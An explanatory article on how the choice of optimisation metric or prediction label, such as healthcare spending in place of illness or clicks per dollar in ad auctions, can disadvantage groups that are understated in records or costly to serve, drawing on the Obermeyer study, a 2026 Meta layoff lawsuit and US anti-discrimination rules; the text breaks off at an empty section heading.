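# How the choice of an optimisation metric can disadvantage people who are costly or hard to serve

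## What an optimisation metric is and how it can overlook a group

An optimisation metric, or objective, is the quantity that developers build or train an automated system to maximise or minimise. An advertising system might maximise clicks per dollar, while a speech recogniser might minimise the share of words it gets wrong. Hospitals, firms and public agencies use such systems to help decide who gets extra medical care, who sees a job advertisement and which unemployed people get help first.

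A system that optimises a metric can serve a group of people badly even when nobody intended it and the metric looks excellent. This can happen when the metric understates what the group needs, or when each member costs more to serve, so that money spent on the group adds less to the total. It can also happen when the group is so small, or so unlike the majority, that mistakes about its members hardly change the overall result.

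### How a vague aim becomes one number

Most of these systems learn from a collection of past cases, called the training set. For each person, it holds some inputs, such as age, postcode or payment history, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish two algorithms that people often treat as one. The "trainer" uses the training set to produce the "screener", which gives each new person a score. The choice of what to predict enters during training, so it is already built into the score an applicant gets. Kleinberg and colleagues call algorithms "exceedingly sensitive" to this choice.

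A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts, for example by offering help. The budget often determines this threshold. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that an organisation usually ranks everyone by score and works down from the top until it has used up a fixed resource. The threshold is then the score of the last person selected. Since the number of places is fixed, a scoring flaw that pushes one person below the threshold moves someone else above it.

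Suppose a city wants to "help those in need" with a hardship fund. Its databases don't record need, but they do record missed rent payments, utility disconnections and past applications for aid. An analyst has to choose one of these as the label for a model to predict, then choose a period and decide whose records to include. If the analyst chooses applications, the model learns to predict who applies. Applying is a proxy for need, a measurable quantity used in place of what the city wants to know. Some households are badly off but never apply, because they have not heard of the fund or cannot manage the form. The model will give them low scores, which will be accurate predictions of the label even though these households need help.

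Researchers call this translation of an aim into a prediction task "problem formulation". For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas spent six months observing how a corporate data science team did it. They describe uncertain, discretionary work in which the right target is rarely obvious. They argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on the formulation as on any property of the model, yet people who assess the ethics of a finished project tend to take the target as given. A study of one team cannot establish how often poor formulations are adopted, but it gives a reason to examine the formulation as well as the model when a system treats a group badly.

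Even targets that sound obvious involve a choice. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed loan payment. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that lenders who agree to predict default still have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. An employer who wants the "best" salespeople could predict annual sales, how well an applicant will work with others, or whether customers will enjoy the encounter. Each target would produce a different shortlist, and possibly a different balance of groups on it.

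Watson-Daniels and colleagues looked for a way to measure how much the choice of target affects who a model selects. For a single target, many models usually predict almost as well as the best one but disagree about individuals, so one can count the people who are inside the top group under one good model and outside it under another. The researchers compared this disagreement with the disagreement caused by changing the target, using data released with a study of a health risk score that predicted spending. Changing the target could move considerably more people in or out of the top group than changing the model did. This result comes from one data set, and the method for computing the disagreement covers only linear models, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Still, developers who spend much more time choosing a model than choosing a target may be putting their effort in the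 wrong place.

The social sciences have a long-standing vocabulary for judging such choices. Need, creditworthiness and socioeconomic status are constructs: abstractions that nobody can observe directly and that a researcher has to infer from things that leave a trace. Construct validity is the question whether a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into the study of computational systems, where it exposes mismatches between a construct and the way a system measures it. They break it into several parts, of which four are easy to try on the hardship fund:

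- Content validity: does the number of applications cover all the relevant aspects of hardship?
- Convergent validity: does it rise and fall with other measures, such as utility disconnections?
- Discriminant validity: does it also vary with something else, such as skill at filling in forms?
- Predictive validity: does it predict things that hardship should lead to, such as evictions?

Validity comes in degrees and depends on context, a point *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adopts from Jacobs and Wallach when it applies their framework to language models that act as judges. Validity is also separate from reliability, which is how stable a measure is when repeated. An application count can be perfectly stable from year to year and still miss the same households every time. A measure can also do well on all four checks across a whole city but fail within one neighbourhood, so an analyst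 who checks only the pooled data may never find out.

### When the record understates one group

Label bias occurs when the gap between the label and what the label is meant to measure is larger for one group than for another. Suppose the record used as the label captures all of the need in group A but only 80% of the need in group B, and the model predicts the record perfectly. A person with a need of 50 then gets a score of 50 in group A but 40 in group B. Members of B must be 25% needier than members of A to get the same score (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), so if the threshold is 50, they qualify only with a need of at least 62.5.

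More data of the same sort will not help, because the model will only learn the understated record more exactly. The developer also cannot detect the problem from the model's measured accuracy, which is computed against that same record. Fixing it requires a different label or a correction to the existing one.

The inputs also affect whether a model reproduces the shortfall. If nothing in the inputs distinguished the two groups, a model trained on equal numbers from each would predict about 90% of need for everybody, and people with equal needs would get equal scores. The shortfall appears in the predictions when the inputs let the model tell the groups apart, and a postcode or a history of using a service will often do that even if the developer has removed group membership from the data. Information about group membership can also help a model correct for bias, as in a case Kleinberg and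 colleagues discuss. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, a model that has race among its inputs can learn that these students go on to get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. This works because the bias is in the letters, which are an input, while the grades, which are the label, are sound. When the label is biased, the same information helps the model reproduce the bias. Whether a model should have access to race therefore depends on which part of the data is wrong.

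In a pending lawsuit filed in July 2026, 26 employees of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, challenge their selection in a round of about 8,000 job cuts. According to ABC7's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026), they claim that Meta chose people partly with internal AI systems, activity monitoring, counts of each employee's use of AI tools, and algorithmically assisted performance rankings. They allege in the complaint that many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected medical or family leave. All 26 had taken such leave, or had requested or received an accommodation for a disability.

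The alleged mechanism is like the 80% example, except that here a high score protects a person instead of bringing help. Someone who takes twelve weeks of leave works 40 weeks out of 52. At the same weekly output as a colleague who works all 52, that person produces 77% of the colleague's yearly total, and would need to produce 30% more per week to match it. Dividing each total by the weeks worked removes the gap. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that one plaintiff alleges the system treated her leave as a gap in her use of AI tools instead of excluding it from the measurement period.

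Meta denies the claims. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a Meta director declared that human business leaders, not AI, made the selections using documented, neutral criteria, including job level, tenure and past performance ratings. This answers part of the allegation, but it would not settle the matter if the ratings counted leave as low output. Holland & Hart observe that human review adds little when a manager simply approves a ranking built on flawed inputs. The evidence so far does not establish whether Meta's ratings had that flaw.

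On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs but accepted that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits". Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that on 24 August, the latest reported step in the case, Orrick thought the plaintiffs unlikely to win a preliminary injunction and found the record too thin to show that they would probably succeed. He also considered the claims better suited to arbitration, where the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. At that point no court had decided whether the scoring worked as the plaintiffs say.

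Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, because one can inspect an objective and a training set but not a manager's motives. They say this depends on the law requiring firms to store these materials and open them to examination. The Meta plaintiffs have had no such access. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Arbitration is also confidential, so other employees in the same position may never learn what an audit finds.

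### When one group costs more to serve

A group can lose out if its members are expensive to help, even when every record is correct. Suppose a programme has a budget of 1,000 and there are two groups of 100 people each, all equally in need. Helping someone costs 10 in group A and 25 in group B, perhaps because people in group B live far away or need an interpreter. The programme's objective is to help as many people as possible.

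The best plan under that objective spends the whole 1,000 on A, helping all 100 people there and nobody in B. Helping one person from each group costs 35, so equal coverage helps about 29 people in each group (1,000 / 35 ≈ 28.6). Splitting the budget equally gives a result between these two.

| What the programme aims for | Helped in A | Helped in B | Total helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many people as possible | 100 | 0 | 100 |
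| Equal spending on each group | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Equal coverage of each group | about 29 | about 29 | about 57 |

A reasonable argument for the first row is that it does the most good for the money if each person gains the same from being helped. Equal coverage leaves some 43 people without help whom the programme could have reached. Anyone who prefers the third row has to think this loss is justified, for instance because people with the same need should have the same chance of help, or because B is expensive to reach only as a result of earlier neglect. These are value judgements, which better data cannot settle.

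The maximising rule responds too crudely to cost. Suppose help for a person in B cost 11 instead of 25, only a tenth more than in A. The rule would still spend the entire budget on A and help nobody in B, because each place in A would be slightly cheaper. Equal coverage would now reach about 48 people in each group, or about 95 altogether, so the programme would give up only about five places to treat the groups alike. The rule funds places in B only if money is left after everyone in A has been helped, or if the objective gives enough extra weight to people in B. At the original costs, a person in B would have to count more than 2.5 times as much as a person in A.

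One less drastic option is to guarantee ten places for B, which would cost 250 and leave enough for 75 people in A, for a total of 85. Whoever runs the programme can see in advance what each such guarantee would cost, which is some advantage over a caseworker's unstated habit of taking the easy cases first.

The same logic applies when a system assigns burdens. Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite work by Black and colleagues on tax audits. Complicated tax returns cost more to audit, so a system that uses predictions to choose audits under a limited budget can end up concentrating on people with lower incomes. In this case, the disadvantaged group is the one that is cheaper to process. Anyone evaluating such a system therefore has to check whether selection helps or harms the people selected.

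### When a group barely moves the average

Developers commonly train a model to minimise its average error across everyone in the data, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 5% of the data and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the average rises by one percentage point. A change to the model that tripled this group's errors would therefore count as an improvement if it cut everyone else's error rate by slightly more than one point.

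Besides being small, a group can be hard to model, either because the inputs carry less information about its members or because the outcome depends on the inputs differently for them. For example, frequent changes of address might signal money trouble for most people but only seasonal work for one minority. A simple model that has to use one rule for everybody will fit the majority's rule, and it will be wrong about the seasonal workers even when their records are complete and cost no more to process. A richer model might learn both rules if the training set includes enough seasonal workers. In that situation, collecting more data on the group can fix the problem, unlike in the case of the understated record.

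### Telling whether the scores treat groups alike

A gap in outcomes between groups is not enough to identify its cause. Kleinberg and colleagues list several possibilities: the screening rule may use group membership outright, the chosen objective or the available inputs may put a group at a disadvantage, or the system may optimise badly. The groups may also differ in the outcome itself, for example because one had worse schools. To distinguish these causes, researchers compare how a score performs in each group, using two common standards.

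A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. Among people with a predicted risk of 30%, for instance, about 30% should have the outcome in both group A and group B. Equal error rates instead require that, at the threshold, the system wrongly flags the same share of people without the outcome in each group and misses the same share of people with it.

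Both sound like minimum conditions for fairness, but they generally cannot hold together when the groups have different base rates (how common the outcome is in each group). Suppose a system flags 80% of the people who have the outcome and 20% of those who do not, in both groups. If half of A and a fifth of B have the outcome, then 80% of the flags in A are correct, but only 50% of the flags in B are. This violates calibration, which requires a flag to mean the same probability of the outcome in both groups. In general, both conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no errors.

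A developer therefore often has to choose between the two standards, and a critic can often find one that the system fails. A more basic problem with both standards is that in practice people check a score against the label, because the label is what they have. In the earlier example, the record captures 80% of need in group B. Everyone with a score of 50, in either group, has a recorded need of 50, so the score passes a calibration check. But it is badly calibrated against actual need, which is 50 for A and 62.5 for B. An auditor can find this out only with a second measure of need that does not share the gap in the first.

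## A health risk score that predicted spending instead of illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated health problems. Patients who join get help from a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to give every patient a risk score, then offer places to those with the highest scores.

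*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used health risk score. By industry estimates cited in the paper, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The developers had trained the tool to predict how much each patient's care would cost, but hospitals used its scores to judge how much care each patient needed. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually have to guess at the objective, but this team could trace the disparity to its cause because it had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later medical records.

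The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital treated them under risk-based contracts, in which a provider gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All were insured. The hospital scored patients every year, so the sample contains about 100,000 patient-years, each covering one patient for one calendar year.

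The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received background information on them and considered whether the programme would help.

The tool calculated a score from one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers excluded race. They trained the tool to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

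### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The score was close to calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health, which they first measured by counting active chronic conditions. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

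| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Spending | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Spending | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Both results can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead of only their number.

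Overall, care for Black patients cost more than care for White patients, averaging $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients were sicker. They had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20) but only 12% more spending. Their average score was also slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, so a hospital that compared only the average scores would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

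Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their illnesses often went untreated until late. Lack of insurance cannot explain this pattern in this sample. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system, including distrust and doctors' biased perceptions. They cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

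The study cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. Whatever the cause, lower spending at a given level of illness lowers the predicted cost. Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, later named the general mistake in the title of a 2021 paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Here A is next year's spending, and B is finding the patients who need help.

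### How many places were at stake

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% of about 100,000 patient-years is about 3,000, so roughly 860 places went from White to Black patients.

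The 46.5% figure is better understood as a measure of how far apart Black and White patients' health was around the threshold than as a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which nobody knows when the hospital hands out places. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, whereas a ranking by health would have moved some sicker White patients up too, since the cost score presumably passed over some of them.

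### Three labels, three selections

For a more realistic comparison, the team trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. They trained each model the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest and shows the share of each outcome they accounted for.

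| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that the models perform similarly on every outcome, while the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles between models. This slightly understates the differences in performance. If a hospital switched from the total-cost model to the chronic-conditions model, the selected patients' share of total spending would be about a quarter smaller, and their share of chronic illness about 40% larger. But the main point holds. Each model does best on the outcome its developers chose as the label, so they cannot decide which label to use by testing accuracy.

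Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, and even the total-cost model selected them at a higher rate than other patients. An auditor who compared the racial makeup of the selected group with that of the hospital's whole population would have found no sign of bias against Black patients. The disparity appears only in a comparison of how ill the patients were.

### What doctors and the manufacturer corrected

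The hospital referred many patients to their doctors, who may have caught some of what the score missed. The programme enrolled people in 1.3% of the patient-years, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a lottery that filled the same number of places at each level of the score. The lottery gave a Black share of 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). They conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but the results are also compatible with no correction.

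The actual enrolment did no better than the lottery at finding sick patients in general. The people enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4% under the lottery. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the group would have had 6.4% of the conditions and been 26.9% Black. The doctors may have had good reasons that the data do not record, such as which patients were willing to take part, and administrative rules also limited who could join. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that a final human decision makes the choice of label harmless.

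After their analysis, the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which they do not name. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The replication shows that the original finding was not due to the habits of one hospital.

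The company and the researchers then changed the label from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was likely, because the new label included health and the researchers measured the result by health. Still, most of the gap disappeared without race as an input or any fairness technique. The comparison used scores calculated on existing records, so it does not show that any patient got a place or became healthier as a result. In 2019 the researchers said that a goal was to bring the improvement into a future version of the product.

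### Whether cost is the right label for saving money

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programme is partly meant to reduce costs, and the patients who will cost the most seem to offer the largest savings. The rest of the industry also predicted cost, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they did so. Insurers need this prediction to set aside enough money for next year, and the score had hardly any label bias when used for that purpose.

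A programme that aims to save money, however, needs to find spending it can prevent. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management reduces costs mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs an expensive, unavoidable treatment will get a high score from an algorithm that predicts cost, but the programme can save little on their care.

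Avoidable cost is therefore a better label than total cost, even for a hospital that cares only about money. In the experiment, the patients selected by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 21.5% of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7% under the total-cost model, and the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even for the chronic-conditions model, which did not predict spending at all, the figure for avoidable spending was 18.2%. On this evidence, total cost was a poor label for both the financial and the medical aim.

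Avoiding costs and improving health still conflict. Moving from the avoidable-cost model to the chronic-conditions model gives up 3.3 percentage points of avoidable spending and raises the Black share by another 5.7 points. A hospital choosing between them has to decide whether it would rather save money or reach the sickest patients. Toyin Ajayi, chief executive of Cityblock Health, is more optimistic. In *AI* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF, Ajayi argues that AI designed for care can lower costs by improving care for the people who are hardest to reach. If that is right, the conflict is smaller than the experiment suggests, but the business of Cityblock, which provides care to more than 100,000 people on public insurance, depends on it.

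All three labels also rest on the assumption that the programme would most help the patients with the greatest needs. The experiment did not test this assumption.

### Whether diagnoses are any better

The count of chronic conditions could have the same weakness as spending. A condition enters the count only after a clinician diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. In this sample, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.31 versus 4.94), though more emergency visits (0.35 versus 0.19).

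This objection mostly strengthens the finding. If Black patients' conditions more often went unrecorded, the true difference at the threshold was larger than the recorded 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8. Recording differences could account for the gap only if clinicians recorded more conditions for Black patients than for equally ill White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues also checked biomarkers, physical measurements that do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculate that a blood pressure difference of this size corresponds to a 7.6% difference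 in overall mortality, and the HbA1c difference to a 30% difference.

The biomarkers address the worry about diagnosis well, but the worry about access less completely. A patient has to reach a clinic before anyone can take a reading, and doctors tend to order an HbA1c test when they already suspect diabetes. Blood pressure is more reliable evidence here because staff measure it at most visits. People who had no visits all year are missing from all of these measures.

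Diagnoses are therefore good enough to expose the bias in a cost label, but a model trained to predict them could still underestimate illness in people with poor access to care. The problem would be worse in a population that included uninsured people, whom this sample excluded.

### Correcting a label when no better one exists

Obermeyer and colleagues had several outcomes to choose from as prediction targets. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared targets using data released with the Obermeyer study, and they argue that if several targets are each reasonable, a combination of them is arguably reasonable too. Their method calculates the lowest and highest share of a group that a system could select across these targets and their combinations. A hospital could use it to check whether its preferred target produces a share near one end of that range. The method cannot help when every available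 target understates the same group's needs, because a weighted average of them will do the same.

For that situation, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) recommends a measurement model, a statistical model that treats the true outcome as unknown and describes how the recorded data arise from it. In one example, a survey records who has been diagnosed with diabetes, but people with diabetes are less likely to have a diagnosis if they lack health insurance. Ordinary regression on the diagnoses would then underestimate the risk for uninsured people.

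Their model works in three steps:

1. Each person has an unobserved severity, which depends on inputs such as demographic and health information. A person has diabetes if the severity is above zero.
2. A person gets a diagnosis only if the severity also exceeds a further threshold, which is higher for people without insurance.
3. The analyst uses public health research to set that threshold, fits the model to the recorded diagnoses, and calculates each person's probability of having the disease.

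Suppose that 12% of uninsured people with certain characteristics have diabetes, but that they have to be one unit sicker on the model's scale before they get a diagnosis. Leaving aside a small random term, only about 5% of the group will be diagnosed, so a model trained on diagnoses will estimate their risk at about 5%. The measurement model adds the unit back and estimates 12%. But if the analyst wrongly adds back only half a unit, the estimate is about 8%.

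Analysts cannot tell from the diagnoses alone which threshold is correct, so the quality of the correction depends on outside knowledge. When that knowledge is limited, Mikhaeil and colleagues advise analysts to vary the assumption and check how much the predictions change. In their diabetes example, the adjusted predictions were more accurate and more equitable than those from ordinary regression, but they present the example as a demonstration of the method, not a case study. Applying the same approach to a cost label would require giving the model each patient's race so that it could add back the missing spending. The researchers acknowledge that using protected group membership this way may conflict with the legal doctrine against treating groups differently.

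Extra inputs can make a biased label more harmful. Mikhaeil and colleagues discuss an example from Zanger-Tishler and others in which a model predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. The level of policing in a neighbourhood helps to predict arrests, but including it can make the model worse at predicting who commits crimes. This happens when, with the other inputs held constant, the new input is related in opposite directions to the proxy and the true outcome. Dropping the input then helps, but in Mikhaeil and colleagues' simulations, a well-specified model of how the proxy relates to the true outcome helps more.

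Extra data about a disadvantaged group may not help either. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven data sets, five containing tables of personal records and two containing medical images. They made eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In the training data, they changed a fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, much as missed diagnoses would. They left the test data unchanged and measured how much more often the model correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group.

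When researchers changed 20% of the labels in a set of chest images, the gap between men and women rose from 1 percentage point to 9. When they changed all the labels, it reached 48. In census data on income, the gap rose from 8 points to 21 and then to 55. When they instead kept the labels correct and removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely, the gap grew significantly in only two of the eight comparisons.

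Wrong labels did the most damage in data sets where the other inputs made group membership easy to infer. In the two data sets where it was hardest to infer, even changing every positive label did not significantly widen the gap. A year of insurance claims probably contains many clues about race, such as the balance between emergency visits and specialist care, so removing race from the health score's inputs would not have offered much protection.

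Ceccon and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data can be better for that group when 20% of the labels are wrong. The reasoning is plausible, because a model trained without the group applies a rule learned from people with correct labels, but the evidence is weak. Leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the reduction was larger than its standard deviation in only one, and in that data set leaving the group out had also reduced the gap when all the labels were correct. The results better support the more modest claim that adding data with biased labels brings the group no clear benefit.

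### Vendors and US regulators by 2026

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other companies would follow the manufacturer's example. Seven years later, experts were still advising hospitals to check the tools themselves. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity. Runquist urges their leaders to demand transparency from vendors and offers a checklist for auditing a tool before they buy it. Hospitals would hardly need this advice if vendors routinely disclosed what their scores predict and how the results differ by race. Runquist adds that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

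Obermeyer later warned in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* that careless use of historical records would "teach algorithms bad lessons". In KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the 2019 study.

The main US rule on the subject comes from section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published updated regulations in the Federal Register (2024), with a section on "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, explains that the term covers anything a provider uses to support clinical decisions, from software to paper flowcharts.

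According to Fierce Healthcare, the rule applies to users of such tools, including hospitals and insurers, who must assess what information their algorithms use. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gives the compliance deadline as 1 May 2025 and says organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use. A hospital that checked only whether race was among the inputs would have found nothing wrong with the 2019 score, because the fault was in the label the score was trained to predict, which was spending instead of illness.

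The rule on decision tools was still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the section on decision tools is not among the affected provisions that HHS listed in the Federal Register (2026). HHS also said it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination. It is less certain how vigorously it will do so for algorithms. The American College of Radiology had already observed that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance made the department's intentions harder to judge.

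Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in any programme with federal funding. HHS had long interpreted it to cover disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it. In July 2026, HHS ended liability on that basis, though it will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when investigating intentional discrimination. A score whose developers left race out and chose the industry's usual label would be hard to challenge under a test of intent.

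Section 1557 may still allow disparate-impact challenges. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the change as limited to Title VI, and Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* counts section 1557 among the laws that adopted a disparate-impact model. But section 1557 defines its ban on racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so a hospital could argue that the narrower reading of Title VI now applies to section 1557 too.

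## Job advertisements and the higher price of reaching women

The health risk score failed because its label, spending, understated how ill Black patients were. In online advertising, the disadvantage can instead come from cost, because many advertisers pay extra to reach women. A system that tries to get the most clicks for a fixed budget will therefore tend to show a job advertisement to men, even if the employer asked to reach both sexes.

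### How an auction decides who sees an ad

An employer who advertises on Facebook supplies text and an image, chooses an audience (such as all adults in the United States), sets a budget and picks an objective, such as views or clicks. Meta then decides which people in that audience see the ad. Researchers call the employer's choice of audience "targeting" and Meta's selection of viewers "delivery".

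Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is the amount the advertiser will pay for the desired result, such as a click. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta bid for them. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will click, and the quality score rates the ad's image and text. The ad with the highest total value gets the space. Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers, and advertisers cannot see them.

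Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each have room for one ad, and an employer has about $2 to advertise a job to them. Meta predicts that 1% of each group will click and bids 50 cents per click, so the job ad's total value, leaving quality aside, is 0.5 cents for every user. The strongest rival ad's total value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 cent for men, and between 0 and 1.5 cents for women because shops bid more for them. The job ad then wins half of the auctions for men and a third of those for women. It gets 500 views from men and 333 from women, so its audience is 60% male.

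If the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, each view costs 0.25 cents on average for both sexes, and the total is $2.08. The employer would see no price difference between men and women on the bill, because the ad loses the auctions in which reaching a woman is expensive. Bidding $1.50 per click would reach everybody but cost $12.50.

A higher click rate among women would help the ad reach more of them, since it raises the ad's total value for them. But at the same bid, women would have to click 50% more often than men for the audience to be balanced.

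### One ad in 191 countries

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) tested a real ad on Facebook in 191 countries, working with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and was aimed at men and women over 18. Lambrecht and Tucker started with a maximum bid of 20 cents per click and raised it, to at most 60 cents, in the 29 countries where too few people saw the ad.

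| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Extra male views | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

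In total, men accounted for 28% more views than women. The gap in the number of people reached was wider, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did.

Women clicked on the ad more often than men in every age group, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain why fewer of them saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook had fewer women to show the ad to. In the United States, 54% of users were women, and women liked and commented on more posts than men. Facebook's planning tool counted 33 million American women interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

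Another possibility was that the algorithm had learned local prejudice from earlier campaigns. If so, the gap should be larger in countries where fewer women work or go to school. Lambrecht and Tucker compared the gap with World Bank figures on women's employment, schooling and legal equality, and found no significant relationship. This test is fairly weak, because the equality index covered only 42 of the countries and the researchers grouped countries with missing data together with the low scorers.

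They also checked whether Facebook was aiming for equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad less to people who click more. They rejected this because clicks varied greatly by age. The totals for men and women were almost the same, at 3,570 and 3,507, so the age pattern does not quite rule out balancing by sex alone. However, there is no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

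### The evidence on price

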